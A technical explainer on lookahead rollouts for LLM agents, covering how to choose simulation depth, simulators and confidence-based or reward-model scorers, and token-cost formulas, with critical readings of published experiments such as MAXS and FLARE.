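# Lookahead rollouts for LLM agents: what each extra step of depth buys, what it costs, and how to choose the depth

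## What a lookahead rollout is and what choosing its depth involves

A lookahead rollout is a short simulation that an agent runs before it commits to its next step. The agent lists a few options, simulates some steps beyond each one, scores where those steps lead, and takes the option with the best score. It then usually discards the simulations. Game programs and industrial controllers used the method for decades before researchers applied it to agents built on large language models (LLMs). Whoever builds such an agent has to choose the lookahead depth, which is the number of steps to simulate. Each extra step requires more computation.

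### How an agent gets into a dead end

An LLM produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An LLM agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly until it finishes a task. Each call yields one reasoning step, such as a line of argument, a search query, or an action in an environment. The program adds the step and any result to the record of the task, and the model reads the whole record before it generates the next step. In *MAXS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this as sᵢ ~ π( · | s₀, …, sᵢ₋₁), meaning that step i is sampled from the model π, given the question s₀ and all earlier steps. Most of the mathematics and science problems in their tests took four to eight steps. Below, T is the number of steps in a task and L is the average number of tokens per step.

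The formula depends only on what has happened so far, so a step can look like a natural continuation and still ruin what comes later. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, give an example from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent handles objects around a house. The agent has to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. It picks up a cellphone from a side table, then finds the alarm clock on a second table but cannot pick it up because it is already holding the phone. The model had given picking up the phone a probability of 0.89. Ma and colleagues saw a similar delay in school mathematics problems. The model's score for the first wrong step fell in the usual range for correct steps, and the wrong solutions did not stand out until a few steps later.

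How often this happens depends on the task. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions by following links through a database of facts. They constructed traps, which are links that score well immediately but lead away from the answer. An agent that always took the best-scoring link chose a trap at its first decision in 55.6% of cases, compared with 23.6% for an agent that simulated ahead. After a first error, the agent that took the best-scoring link recovered in 5.4% of cases, and the agent that simulated ahead recovered in 22.4%. When the researchers forced a correct first link, all strategies did equally well. These conditions favour lookahead because the agents could simulate the database exactly.

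### One decision at three depths

In a made-up example, an agent must book a train and a hotel room for less than 300 euros in total. Its next step is to buy one of two non-refundable train tickets. Ticket A costs 90 euros, and its train arrives at 23:40. Ticket B costs 120 euros, and its train arrives at 18:10. Each score below is an estimate of the chance that the whole task ends well.

| Depth | What the agent simulates after buying the ticket | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
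|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.65 | A |
| 1 | A hotel search, which finds one room at 170 euros: 260 euros in total with A, 290 with B | 0.85 | 0.70 | A |
| 2 | The search, then the booking: the hotel refuses A's arrival time, because reception closes at 22:00, and accepts B's | 0.05 | 0.95 | B |

At depth 1, the agent simulates two steps, one per candidate, and still buys the wrong ticket. Depth 2 takes four simulated steps and reverses the choice. Depth 3 would take six and change nothing. For a single decision, then, the benefit comes all at once, when the rollout is deep enough to reach the consequence. Averaged over many tasks with consequences at different depths, the benefit rises gradually.

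All this assumes that the simulation gets the reception hours right. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a case where a simulation did harm. An agent in ALFWorld stood at a bin where it had just seen the CD it needed. On a scale from 1 to 9, it scored taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the bin, where it already was, at 6.82. It then simulated going to the bin, predicted that it would arrive and find the CD, and raised that action's score to 7.47, above the score for taking the CD. The game's real response, "Nothing happens", would have lowered it to 5.04. Small prediction errors also accumulate rapidly over several simulated steps, as *ProAct* (2026) points out, so deeper rollouts are less reliable.

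### Depth, width, scorer and world model

Lookahead depth, k, is the number of steps the agent simulates beyond a candidate step. Width has two parts, the number of candidates the agent compares (b) and the number of rollouts it runs from each (m). In the ticket example, b is 2 and m is 1. One decision takes up to b × m × k simulated steps. Running several rollouts from each candidate helps when the continuation involves chance, because the agent can average over them.

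The scorer turns a candidate and its rollouts into a number. It can be the model's confidence in the text, a model prompted to give a grade, a separate model trained to grade steps, or a real test such as running the code. The world model predicts how the environment will respond to an action, so the agent can simulate a purchase without making it. In the example above, it supplied the hotel list and the refusal. A rollout that consists only of reasoning needs no world model. In many agents, one LLM proposes the steps, predicts the responses and scores the candidates.

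Papers count depth in different ways, so their depths must be converted before they can be compared. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, counts the candidate itself as a step, so an ℓ-step lookahead there has depth k = ℓ − 1 in this report. In several LLM agents, "one-step lookahead" means that the world model predicts only the immediate response to each candidate, which falls between depth 0 and depth 1. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes such an agent. At each step, one model call proposes b candidates, the world model predicts the next state for each, another call selects the best candidate, and the agent executes it. This takes b + 2 calls per step. With five candidates, that is seven times as many calls as ReAct, a standard design in which the agent generates one step, acts and reads the result.

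Lookahead decoding and speculative decoding speed up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. They do not help an agent choose between steps. In reinforcement learning, a rollout is an answer that the model generates for a training algorithm to learn from. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to branch and prune such answers to make them more varied.

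### Two baselines

The measured benefit of lookahead depends heavily on the baseline. In a single pass, the model generates one continuation and the agent follows it. At depth 0, the agent generates b candidates and scores them without simulating anything. Comparing a single pass with depth 0 therefore measures the value of choosing among alternatives, and only increasing the depth beyond 0 measures the value of simulation.

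Chen and Chen ran both baselines on 134 ALFWorld games. Qwen-27B solved 74.6% in a single pass, 81.3% when it scored candidates without simulation, and 90.3% when it also simulated each candidate's immediate outcome. If we compared the last result only with the single pass, we would attribute 15.7 points to simulation, although 6.7 of them came from choosing among candidates. Gemma-31B solved 77.6%, 70.9% and 76.9% under the same three conditions. The same comparison would make lookahead look slightly harmful for Gemma, but scoring candidates without simulation caused the drop, and adding simulation recovered most of it. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for Gemma's gain from simulation runs from 0.7 to 11.2 points, but the order of the baselines clearly differs between the two models.

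The baselines also differ in how many tokens they use. On MiMo-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, Zhang and colleagues measured 52.9% accuracy in a single pass, 58.5% for their agent without lookahead, and 63.5% for the full agent. The agent without lookahead used about nine times as many tokens as the single pass, and the full agent used four times as many as the agent without lookahead.

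### Simulating several steps and committing to one

After a five-step rollout, the agent takes only one real step before planning again. It executes the winning candidate, discards the simulated steps that followed it and observes what really happens. Engineers call this receding-horizon control because the end of the simulated stretch moves forward with every real step. Model predictive control works this way. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s, and Ma and colleagues apply it to LLM agents.

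The argument for replanning is that each real observation replaces a prediction with a fact, whereas an agent that carries out a whole simulated plan keeps acting on its early errors. In ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues' planner, which replans after every action, solved 77.8% of tasks, while a tree search that committed to its full plan solved 73.5%. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the gap is at best weak evidence for replanning.

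Replanning after every step also multiplies the computation needed for lookahead by T. Some designs replan less often. In *Mind-Studio* (2026), a video game agent receives a table of simulated branches and commits to one action or a short run of actions from it. The system counts a subgoal as reached only when the real game confirms it. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares agents that plan one step at a time with agents that plan the whole task and replan only when necessary. On question answering with data tools, step-by-step planning had no consistent advantage in accuracy, and whole-task planning used substantially fewer tokens. However, the tasks were well defined, and step-by-step planning may still be preferable in uncertain environments, according to the paper.

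### Between beam search and tree search

Beam search also considers alternatives, but it ranks them only by the steps already taken. It keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each by one step, and drops all but those with the highest total scores. It doesn't simulate what a partial solution leads to, so it drops a path whose reward comes late, just as a single pass would. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, beam search fell into the first-step trap in 71.9% of cases, more often than the agent without search. They also prove that no fixed beam width removes the problem.

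Monte Carlo tree search does more than a plain rollout. It builds a tree of possible steps and returns to it many times. Each time it walks down from the current state to a promising branch, adds a new step there, simulates onwards, scores the result and passes the score back up to every step on the path. A common rule for the walk picks the action a in state s with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √( log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) ),

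where Q is the average result so far for that action, N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s, a) counts the tries of the action, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Tree search thus spends more simulation where the results look good, and a late discovery can change the value of an early step. A plain lookahead rollout treats every candidate alike, with m simulations of k steps, and keeps no tree. This makes its cost easy to predict and leaves depth as a number that one can set.

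### Where the method comes from

The idea of searching to a limited depth and then estimating goes back to chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) proposed that a program look some moves ahead and score the resulting positions with an approximate formula. A program with a fixed depth misses a loss that lies one move past the limit, as with the ticket at depth 1. This weakness later became known as the horizon effect.

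Chess programmers were also the first to measure how much an extra unit of depth improves play. Ken Thompson's program Belle improved almost linearly between depths of 3 and 9, gaining roughly 200 rating points for each additional ply (a move by one player). Heinz later had the program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies, mostly with one side searching a ply deeper, and found with 95% confidence that each extra ply helps less as depth increases. Measurements that stop at too shallow a depth can miss this decline.

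Rollouts come from backgammon, where dice make the tree of possible games too large for deep search. Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, introduced them as a way to improve a program's decisions during play. Tesauro and Galperin (1996, reissued in 2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, argued that rollouts need less computation than a full search. With b candidate moves at each step and a depth of k, searching all continuations grows as bᵏ, while running m rollouts per candidate grows as m × b × k. For five candidates and depth 4, that is 625 against 20m. Their program played each legal move out to the end of the game many times, with a simple base player choosing the later moves, and averaged the results. For slower and stronger base players, they stopped the rollouts after 7 or 11 steps and used a neural network to estimate the rest.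 Seven-step rollouts reduced the average error per move from 0.0120 to 0.0018 points, though they acknowledge that the same network had helped produce the reference values used to measure the error. A faster version took 18 seconds per move instead of 65 and reduced the error to 0.0027.

Dynamic programming, the mathematics of sequential decisions, explains why this works. A rollout picks the action that would be best now if the base player made every later decision, and under suitable assumptions the resulting choices are at least as good as the base player's own. Bertsekas adds that when the search covers all sequences of actions, performance improves with the length of the lookahead, and a long enough lookahead is essentially optimal even if the final estimate is poor. But *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) stresses that the guarantee of improvement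 requires perfect knowledge of how the system responds. That knowledge is available in backgammon but not to an LLM that guesses the contents of the next web page, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a deeper rollout will help an LLM agent.

The method reached LLMs in 2023. Reasoning via Planning, by Shibo Hao and colleagues, used a language model as its own world model and searched over its predictions. Tree of Thoughts, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, had a model generate several branching lines of thought and evaluate them itself.

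### Accuracy and tokens as two curves

Running one agent on the same set of tasks at depths 0, 1, 2 and so on gives two measurements at each depth k: the share of tasks solved, A(k), and the average tokens per task, C(k). Token use normally rises with depth, because each extra step of depth adds up to b × m simulated steps to every decision. Better choices can offset part of this increase by shortening the task. In Chen and Chen's experiment, simulation cut Qwen-27B's average game from 17.3 steps to 13.7. Accuracy changes less regularly with depth and may rise, flatten or fall. For Zhang and colleagues' agent, it rose between depths 3 and 4 and then stayed between 85.3% and 85.8%, while tokens grew by half from depth 4 to depth 6.

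Choosing a depth means reading the two curves together. The useful quantity is the marginal cost, the extra tokens per extra correct answer:

[C(k + 1) − C(k)] / [A(k + 1) − A(k)].

Suppose going from depth 1 to depth 2 adds 10,000 tokens per task and raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. Each additional correct answer then requires 200,000 tokens. If depth 3 adds another 10,000 tokens and raises accuracy only to 66%, each additional correct answer requires a million tokens. Whether that is too much depends on what a correct answer is worth and what else the same tokens could be used for.

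## Build the rollout and choose how to score it

The curves A(k) and C(k) are specific to one simulator and one scorer. Changing either can move the depth at which accuracy stops rising, so a builder should choose both before taking measurements at different depths.

### Four ways to simulate a step

| Simulator | What it needs | When it is unavailable or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | A prompt | The model does not know how the environment behaves |
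| A separate world model | A more knowledgeable model, or recorded runs to train one | Recordings are scarce |
| Code that imitates the environment | Rules that fit into a program | The rules are unknown or too open-ended to write down |
| The real environment | A way to restore an earlier state | Actions cannot be undone, or restoring takes too long |

The agent's own model is the easiest to set up. If the next steps are pure reasoning, the model just keeps writing, and the rollout is a sample of what the agent might really have done next. If the steps are actions, the model also has to predict the responses. Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, prompt one LLM to propose actions, to predict the next observation and reward, and to estimate the value of the state where the simulation stops. An action's score is

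Q = r − λ + γV,

where r is the predicted reward, λ is a small penalty per step, V is the estimated value of the predicted state, and γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. All three prompts include short facts that the LLM extracted from earlier attempts, such as the position of a hole in a frozen lake. The agent keeps a new fact only if it makes the LLM's predictions about the last attempt more accurate.

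A model cannot gain knowledge it lacks by simulating its own actions. Chen and Chen tested this on 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld, using a planning program to find the best action for each. Showing the scorer the true next observation for every candidate raised the share of correct choices by 8.1 to 11.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Showing it the model's own predictions changed the share by at most 1.2 points. The errors that mattered were about whether an action would work at all. Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. Over whole games, simulation gained Qwen-27B 9.0 points, but a note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place gained 6.0 without predicting anything. Such a note takes almost no compute to produce, so it is worth trying first.

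A separate world model helps if it is more capable than the scorer. When Chen and Chen gave Llama-8B simulations from Qwen-27B, Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5.0 points, but Llama-8B's simulations lowered the accuracy of the two larger models by 3.3 and 2.5 points. A builder can also train a world model on records of a state, an action and the state that followed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how much data this takes. In ALFWorld, improvement levels off at about 20,000 recorded runs, and the trained models predict single steps with about 99% accuracy. Models were still improving at 70,000 runs in a simulated web shop and at 160,000 in a collection of software tools.

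Without such records, the builder has to prompt an existing model, whose errors add up over several steps. LLMs could identify the correct next state more than 75% of the time but rarely scored above 65% on whole procedures. Li and colleagues point out that overall similarity to the real page is a poor test of a world model. A predicted shop page can match the real one almost word for word and still lack the product the agent needs.

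The program should call the world model directly rather than offer it to the agent as an optional tool. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents tend not to use such a tool even when it would help, and that larger and more capable models use it even less. When agents did use it, they often simulated only one future or overrode the result with their own confident reasoning.

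An LLM can write a game's rules as code once, so that later rollouts run the code instead of calling an LLM to predict each step. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), an LLM reads the rules of a game and some sample play, then writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next state and detects the end of the game. For games with hidden information, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) adds a function that samples a history consistent with what the player has seen. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that tree search over such a program won 29 games to 1 in Connect Four against the same LLM choosing moves directly. The model calls for all of that paper's experiments cost about two dollars.

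Outside board games, the program may be wrong. *Mind-Studio* had an LLM write simulators for Atari games from recorded play. In the shooting game Assault, with Qwen3-Coder-480B choosing the actions, the program predicted the player's exact position for 95% of the chosen actions, while the LLM's direct predictions were right for 3%. The agent scored 84 with the program, 63 with the LLM's predictions, and only 21 with previews from the real game. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference. Across 56 comparisons, the more accurate simulator did better in 16, tied in 28 and did worse in 12. The programs were also deterministic, so they could not represent enemies that move or reappear at random.

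Running rollouts in the real environment avoids prediction errors, but the agent has to return to its starting point after each one. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), a web agent does this by resetting the site and repeating its earlier actions, because the browser's back button loses the scroll position and any text typed into forms. This becomes slow late in a task. At step 10, trying four candidate actions with two further steps each takes 12 new actions and up to 36 repeated ones. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a safer version, which repeats the actions in a second browser tab and switches to it only if the pages match saved snapshots.

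Agents that work inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, can save and restore its whole state instead. *DeltaBox* (2026) shows how to do this in milliseconds. Speed matters because an agent that must relaunch its tools after every attempt either tries fewer alternatives or uses much more time and memory (*TimeTravelContainer*, 2026). *Planarian* (2026) uses snapshots for tree search on nine system-administration tasks. Waiting for the LLM hid part of the snapshot overhead, so slow snapshots would be more noticeable with faster models.

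Restoring a snapshot does not undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email or a purchased ticket. *R-WoM* (2025) gives irreversible and costly actions as the reason for simulating with a world model. An agent can also combine simulators. In MAXS (Zhang and colleagues), the model writes the reasoning in a rollout itself but can run real code for the calculations, which leave nothing to undo.

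### How MAXS scores a rollout

MAXS scores a rollout using only the log-probabilities that the model assigned to its own text, where 0 means certainty and more negative numbers mean less confidence. Let gₙ be the log-probability of the n-th simulated step. For each real step, the agent does the following.

1. It samples four candidate steps (b = 4).

2. It continues each candidate once, for up to four more steps (m = 1, k = 4). A rollout can be shorter if the solution finishes.

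3. It computes the average log-probability of the simulated future, F = (1/k) Σ gₙ. The advantage is the change since the previous real step, and its reward is an exponential of that change:

 Aᵢ = Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁, R_adv = exp(Aᵢ / τ).

4. It computes how much confidence varies around the average. Lower variance earns a higher reward:

 V_step = (1/k) Σ (gₙ − F)², R_step = exp(−V_step / τ).

5. It takes the change in confidence from each simulated step to the next, δₙ = gₙ₊₁ − gₙ, and computes how much these changes vary around their own average, δ̄:

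 V_slope = (1/(k − 1)) Σ (δₙ − δ̄)², R_slope = exp(−V_slope / τ).

6. It rescales each reward against the other candidates, so that the values sum to 1, and adds them with fixed weights:

 R = 0.5 Norm(R_adv) + 0.3 Norm(R_step) + 0.2 Norm(R_slope),

 where Norm(x) = exp(x / τ) / Σ exp(x′ / τ), summed over all candidates.

7. It samples one candidate with probability proportional to exp(R / τ), and discards the simulated steps that followed it.

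The temperature τ is 0.6, and lower values would make differences between candidates count for more. A separate rule stops the lookahead early when the candidates' rewards are nearly equal.

Zhang and colleagues define F as the probability of the future. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) use the same advantage formula in *φ-Decoding* and say they compute it from average log-probabilities, so that long futures do not score badly just for being long. Since MAXS normally keeps only one path at a time, Fᵢ₋₁ is the same for every candidate. Subtracting it therefore changes how strongly the differences count, but not which candidate has the highest advantage.

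The scoring also depends on the depth. With one simulated step, there is no variation between steps, so R_step is the same for every candidate. With two steps, there is only one slope, so R_slope is the same for every candidate. All three scores help separate candidates only at depth 3 or more. Comparing MAXS at depths 1, 2 and 3 therefore changes the scoring as well as the amount of foresight.

### Two futures with the same average

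Suppose the agent has just two candidates, and their futures are equally probable overall.

| | Even future | Uneven future |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | −0.2, −0.3, −0.2, −0.3 | −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.85 |
| Average, F | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Step variance | 0.0025 | 0.12 |
| Slope variance | 0.009 | 0.142 |
| Combined reward, R | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Chance of selection | 53% | 47% |

The two futures have the same advantage, so the choice between them depends on their variance scores. The even future scores only slightly better because repeated rescaling shrinks a 48-fold difference in step variance to a few percentage points.

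The last step of the uneven future has a probability of about 43%, compared with 95% for each step before it. This drop may mean that the last step is a guess, or that it is necessary but hard to predict. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the first reading. On a set of logic questions, log-probabilities varied less along correct solutions (variance 0.249) than along incorrect ones (0.994). These figures are averages over many solutions, however, and a bad solution can also have even probabilities.

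Under the slope score, a rollout can earn the maximum reward even if its confidence falls steadily. With log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, for example, every slope is −0.1, so the slope variance is zero. Zhang and colleagues state that low slope variance limits the difference in confidence between any two steps. This example contradicts their claim, which implies that all four values must be equal when the slope variance is zero. Their proof works only by assuming that the average slope is close to zero.

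### What each score contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed the scores one at a time and measured average accuracy on five math and science benchmarks. They also tested different weights, including zero for both variance scores.

| Scores in use | MiMo-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 63.5% | 42.9% |
| Without slope variance | 62.4% | 38.8% |
| Without step variance | 61.4% | 37.7% |
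| Without advantage | 61.0% | 36.9% |
| Advantage alone | 55.2% | – |
| No lookahead | 58.5% | 33.4% |

They conclude that the advantage matters most, because removing it lowers accuracy the most. The fifth row is evidence against this. On MiMo-VL-7B, the advantage alone did worse than no lookahead at all, while the two variance scores without it reached 61.0%. The variance scores probably overlap, so removing only one understates their combined contribution because the other largely makes up for it. They used the same benchmarks to compare weights and to produce the headline result, so the chosen weights may do slightly worse on new problems.

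In the 55.2% result, the agent spent compute on rollouts and ended up less accurate. A builder who ran a depth sweep with that scorer could have wrongly concluded that lookahead does not work on these tasks.

### Other scores that rely on the model's confidence

Predictive Decoding, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses the probability of the whole rollout. It selects a candidate a with probability

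p(a) ∝ P(a | past) · exp( E[P(a, future | past)] / τ ),

where E is the average over simulated futures. In practice, the agent samples several rollouts, gives each a weight of exp(P / τ), draws one at random according to the weights, and keeps its first step. The two futures in the table above would tie under this rule too, given equally probable first steps, because each has a total log-probability of −1.0.

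Foresight does not always bring a model's scores closer to human judgement. Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo grade partial ALFWorld games, and the correlation between its grades and human labels rose from 0.133 to 0.291 when it could also read three simulated future steps. They also tested Llama-3-8B on school mathematics, using text probability as the score, and there the correlation fell from 0.417 to 0.376 with foresight.

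φ-Decoding adds a second opinion. Xu and colleagues warn that a model can be exceptionally confident in a wrong step, so they also group similar futures into clusters and reward candidates whose futures fall into large ones:

C = (futures in the candidate's cluster) / (all futures),

R = Norm(A) + Norm(C).

If three of four rollouts head towards the same answer, those three each have C = 0.75 and the fourth has C = 0.25. Removing the clustering lowered average accuracy by 0.95 to 1.97 points, depending on the model, while removing the simulated futures altogether lowered it by 2.98 to 6.09 points. Agreement is useful when the rollouts make different errors, but if the same model writes every future and tends to make the same mistake, that mistake can form the largest cluster.

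Martingale Foresight Sampling drops the clustering and averages the advantage over several rollouts per candidate:

V(a) = E[Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁ | past, a].

The name comes from probability theory, where a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The method looks for steps after which confidence should rise. If F were the true chance of a correct answer, this rule would be sound, because V(a) would be how much choosing a improves that chance over letting the model continue as usual. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the model's confidence tracks quality.

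They compared their score with φ-Decoding's, keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.2% on the logic questions and from 37.2% to 38.2% on 500 mathematics problems, with about a third less computation. The mathematics gain is only five problems and may not be real. Elsewhere, the paper reports 37.2% for the new score at the stated setting and 38.2% at a different one. The saving in computation is better supported than the gain in accuracy.

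### Confidence is not reward

Zhang and colleagues justify their lookahead with Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming. It states that the value of a situation s is the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes next:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ E V*(s′) ].

The recursion is correct when R measures what the agent should achieve, for example 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. MAXS instead computes R from the model's confidence, so the recursion can at best find a solution in which the model is highly and evenly confident.

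Even that claim is too strong, because the formula assumes the best possible choices after the candidate, while the rollouts contain the model's ordinary choices. The combined reward also depends on which other candidates the agent sampled, so the same step can earn different rewards on different occasions, even though its true value doesn't change. The Bellman argument supports looking ahead with a good scorer, but it doesn't show that this scorer is good.

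A failure that Zhang and colleagues published illustrates the difference. The agent had to find the age difference between two people in a photograph. One candidate step used a search tool to identify them, got ambiguous results and scored −0.205. The other relied on the model's own recognition of the faces, gave a coherent explanation and scored −0.123. (These scores cannot be the combined reward R, which is always positive.) The agent chose the second step, but the model had misidentified the people. The agent then looked up the wrong birth dates, subtracted them correctly and answered 15 years instead of 7.

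The misidentification led to a wrong answer, so it would have scored zero under a true reward. It won under the confidence score because the search had revealed uncertainty. More simulated steps would probably not have exposed the error, because the later lookups and arithmetic were sound for the people the model had named. Clustering would have caught it only if other rollouts had identified the people differently.

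### Scorers that use other information

A process reward model replaces confidence with a trained estimate of whether each step is leading to a correct answer. Ma and colleagues tried both kinds of scorer with Llama-3-8B on school mathematics. When the model scored its own rollouts, accuracy rose from 71.3% in a single pass to 78.5%. In a separate experiment with Math-Shepherd, a reward model for mathematics, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 87.9%. Generating the rollouts in the second experiment took about 13% more computation than in the first, and running the reward model added less than 2% to that. Much of the improvement came from the scorer rather than from lookahead, since using Math-Shepherd only to rank complete answers gave 85.9%.

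If a suitable reward model exists, it is a much better starting point than raw confidence. But Xu and colleagues point out that many kinds of task have none, and a search can also exploit a reward model's mistakes.

In some tasks, a test or a hand-written rule can score the rollout. A coding agent can run its program against test cases, and a game agent can count completed subgoals. These scores are more trustworthy but often come late, so the rollout has to be long enough to reach them. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a hand-written measure of progress in ALFWorld. The model solved 7.5% of games when the measure was applied only to the candidate step, and 13.4% when it also simulated six steps.

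A prompted judge needs neither training data nor a test. Chen and Chen's judge rates each candidate from 1 to 9 after reading a description of the simulated outcome. Instead of taking a single rating, they average over the probabilities that the model gives to the nine digits:

score = Σ r · p(r), for r = 1 to 9.

This avoids most of the ties that would be common with whole numbers. It also uses information that a single rating loses, such as whether the model favored 6 and 8 about equally or strongly favored 7.

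The judge bases its score on the simulated outcomes, so errors in the simulation affect the score. When Chen and Chen described successful actions as failures and failed actions as successes, the share of correct choices fell by 7.5 to 9.8 points. Neutral text of the same length as a simulation changed it by at most 1.1 points. When they kept the models' own simulations and used the real environment only to correct whether each action would work, the share was 2.1 to 5.2 points higher than with no lookahead. An environment that can check whether an action is possible without carrying it out would provide the same correction, even if a full rollout there is too slow or too risky.

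## Count the tokens that each extra step of depth will cost

Once the simulator and the scorer are fixed, a builder can estimate most of C(k), the tokens per task at depth k, from the number of steps in the task (T), the tokens per step (L), the candidates per decision (b) and the rollouts per candidate (m). The builder can then see which depths fit the token budget before running an experiment.

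### Steps that the model has to write

At each decision, the model writes b candidate steps. It then continues each candidate m times for k steps, which adds b × m × k simulated steps. Over T decisions, this gives

generated tokens ≈ T · b · L · (1 + mk).

The winning candidate becomes the real step, so the model doesn't have to write it again. L should include any hidden reasoning the model produces before a step, because providers usually bill it as output. With m = 1, each decision takes b(k + 1) steps, which is the N(k + 1) rule that some comparisons use to equalise budgets.

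Tokens therefore grow in a straight line, by T · b · m · L for each extra step of depth. For short tasks this is too pessimistic, because a rollout stops when the task ends. At the last decision there is nothing left to simulate, at the one before it there is at most one step, and so on. For a depth below T, the simulated steps in one line of rollouts add up over the whole task to

0 + 1 + … + (k − 1) + k(T − k) = kT − k(k + 1)/2.

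The table below applies both counts to a task with six steps, four candidates and one rollout per candidate. The last column is for a search that also branches four ways at every simulated step.

| Depth k | Steps written, all rollouts full length | Steps written, rollouts stop with the task | Same, with branching at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 104 |
| 2 | 72 | 60 | 360 |
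| 3 | 96 | 72 | 1,128 |
| 4 | 120 | 80 | 3,176 |

In the third column, the increases are 20, 16, 12 and 8 steps. Because each extra step of depth adds fewer steps than the one before, accuracy gains can shrink somewhat without raising the number of steps added per point of accuracy. In a 50-step task the increases barely shrink, from 196 steps for the first step of depth to 184 for the fourth.

A real agent can use more or fewer tokens than these predictions. An agent that stops its rollouts early when the candidates score alike will use fewer. For the MAXS agent, token use grew by half between depths 4 and 6, while the formula predicts 40% with full-length rollouts and 5% for a six-step task with the stopping rule.

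### When every simulated step branches

If the agent considers b alternatives at every simulated step, one decision takes

b + b² + … + b^(k+1) = b(b^(k+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

steps, which grows roughly as b^(k+1). Holt and colleagues' planner searches this way. It proposes up to four actions in each simulated state and looks three levels down, counting the candidate, so k = 2. Without any savings, one real step would need 84 calls to predict outcomes, 21 to propose actions and 64 to estimate the value of the final states, or 169 in all.

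The planner avoids some of these calls by storing each result and reusing it when a later call has identical inputs. It also stops extending a branch when the simulated game ends. Even so, it used about 23 times as many tokens as ReAct in an ALFWorld run (827,931 versus 35,530).

On a frozen lake with 16 squares, the same planner used about 4,420 tokens per action at k = 0 and 4,000 at k = 1, although the number of outcomes to predict should have risen from 4 to 20. This may be because the planner reused results and some simulated moves ended in holes, or because the two versions had learned different facts and put them into their prompts. For Tree of Thoughts, another branching search, Holt and colleagues report 515, 1,531, 3,573, 4,391 and 4,945 tokens per action at search depths 1 to 5, so growth slowed sharply after depth 3. The exponential formula therefore gives an upper limit, and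 actual token use has to be measured from a log.

Published token counts are also worth checking. For a third search method on the same lake, the token counts and confidence intervals at depths 2 and 3 are exactly two and three times those at depth 1, so the figures for depths 2 and 3 were probably calculated by multiplication rather than measured.

Monte Carlo tree search limits the growth in tokens by fixing the number of simulations. FLARE, Wang and colleagues' planner, runs 16 simulations per decision to a depth of three steps, and its token use grows at most linearly with both numbers. The database supplies every next state, so fetching one takes no tokens. The model only proposes up to eight candidates in each new state and scores finished rollouts, and an extra step of depth mostly adds text for it to read when scoring.

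Two further techniques reduce FLARE's token use. Pruning restricts the search to candidates the model proposed. FLARE also keeps up to 200 scored rollouts in a memory and reuses a score when a new rollout is at least 0.9 similar to an old one. Wang and colleagues removed each technique in turn and averaged the results over three sets of questions.

| Version | Correct answers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
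| Full planner | 74.9% | 21,000 |
| No memory | 74.6% | 34,000 |
| No memory, held to about the full planner's tokens | 72.7% | 22,000 |
| No pruning | 69.5% | 15,000 |
| No pruning, with enough search to match the full planner's accuracy | 75.4% | 61,000 |

Reusing scores saved 38% of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. The saving was 46% on the question set with the longest chains of links and 22% on a set where one or two links usually suffice. When Wang and colleagues removed the memory and held tokens constant, accuracy fell on two of the three sets. They write that it fell on all three, but their figures for the third are 85.7% without the memory and 85.6% with it.

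With the number of simulations held at 16, removing pruning reduced token use, probably because the model no longer had to propose candidates. But the simulations then had to cover many more links, and accuracy fell by more than five points. Recovering that accuracy took almost three times as many tokens as the full planner used. A builder whose deep search uses too many tokens should therefore check whether it can be narrowed before reducing its depth.

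### Text that the model has to read again

The formulas so far count only what the model writes, but it also reads the whole record of the task at every call. Suppose the record is R tokens long at some decision and each step, real or simulated, takes its own call. The input for that decision is then

b · [ R(1 + mk) + mL · k(k + 1)/2 ].

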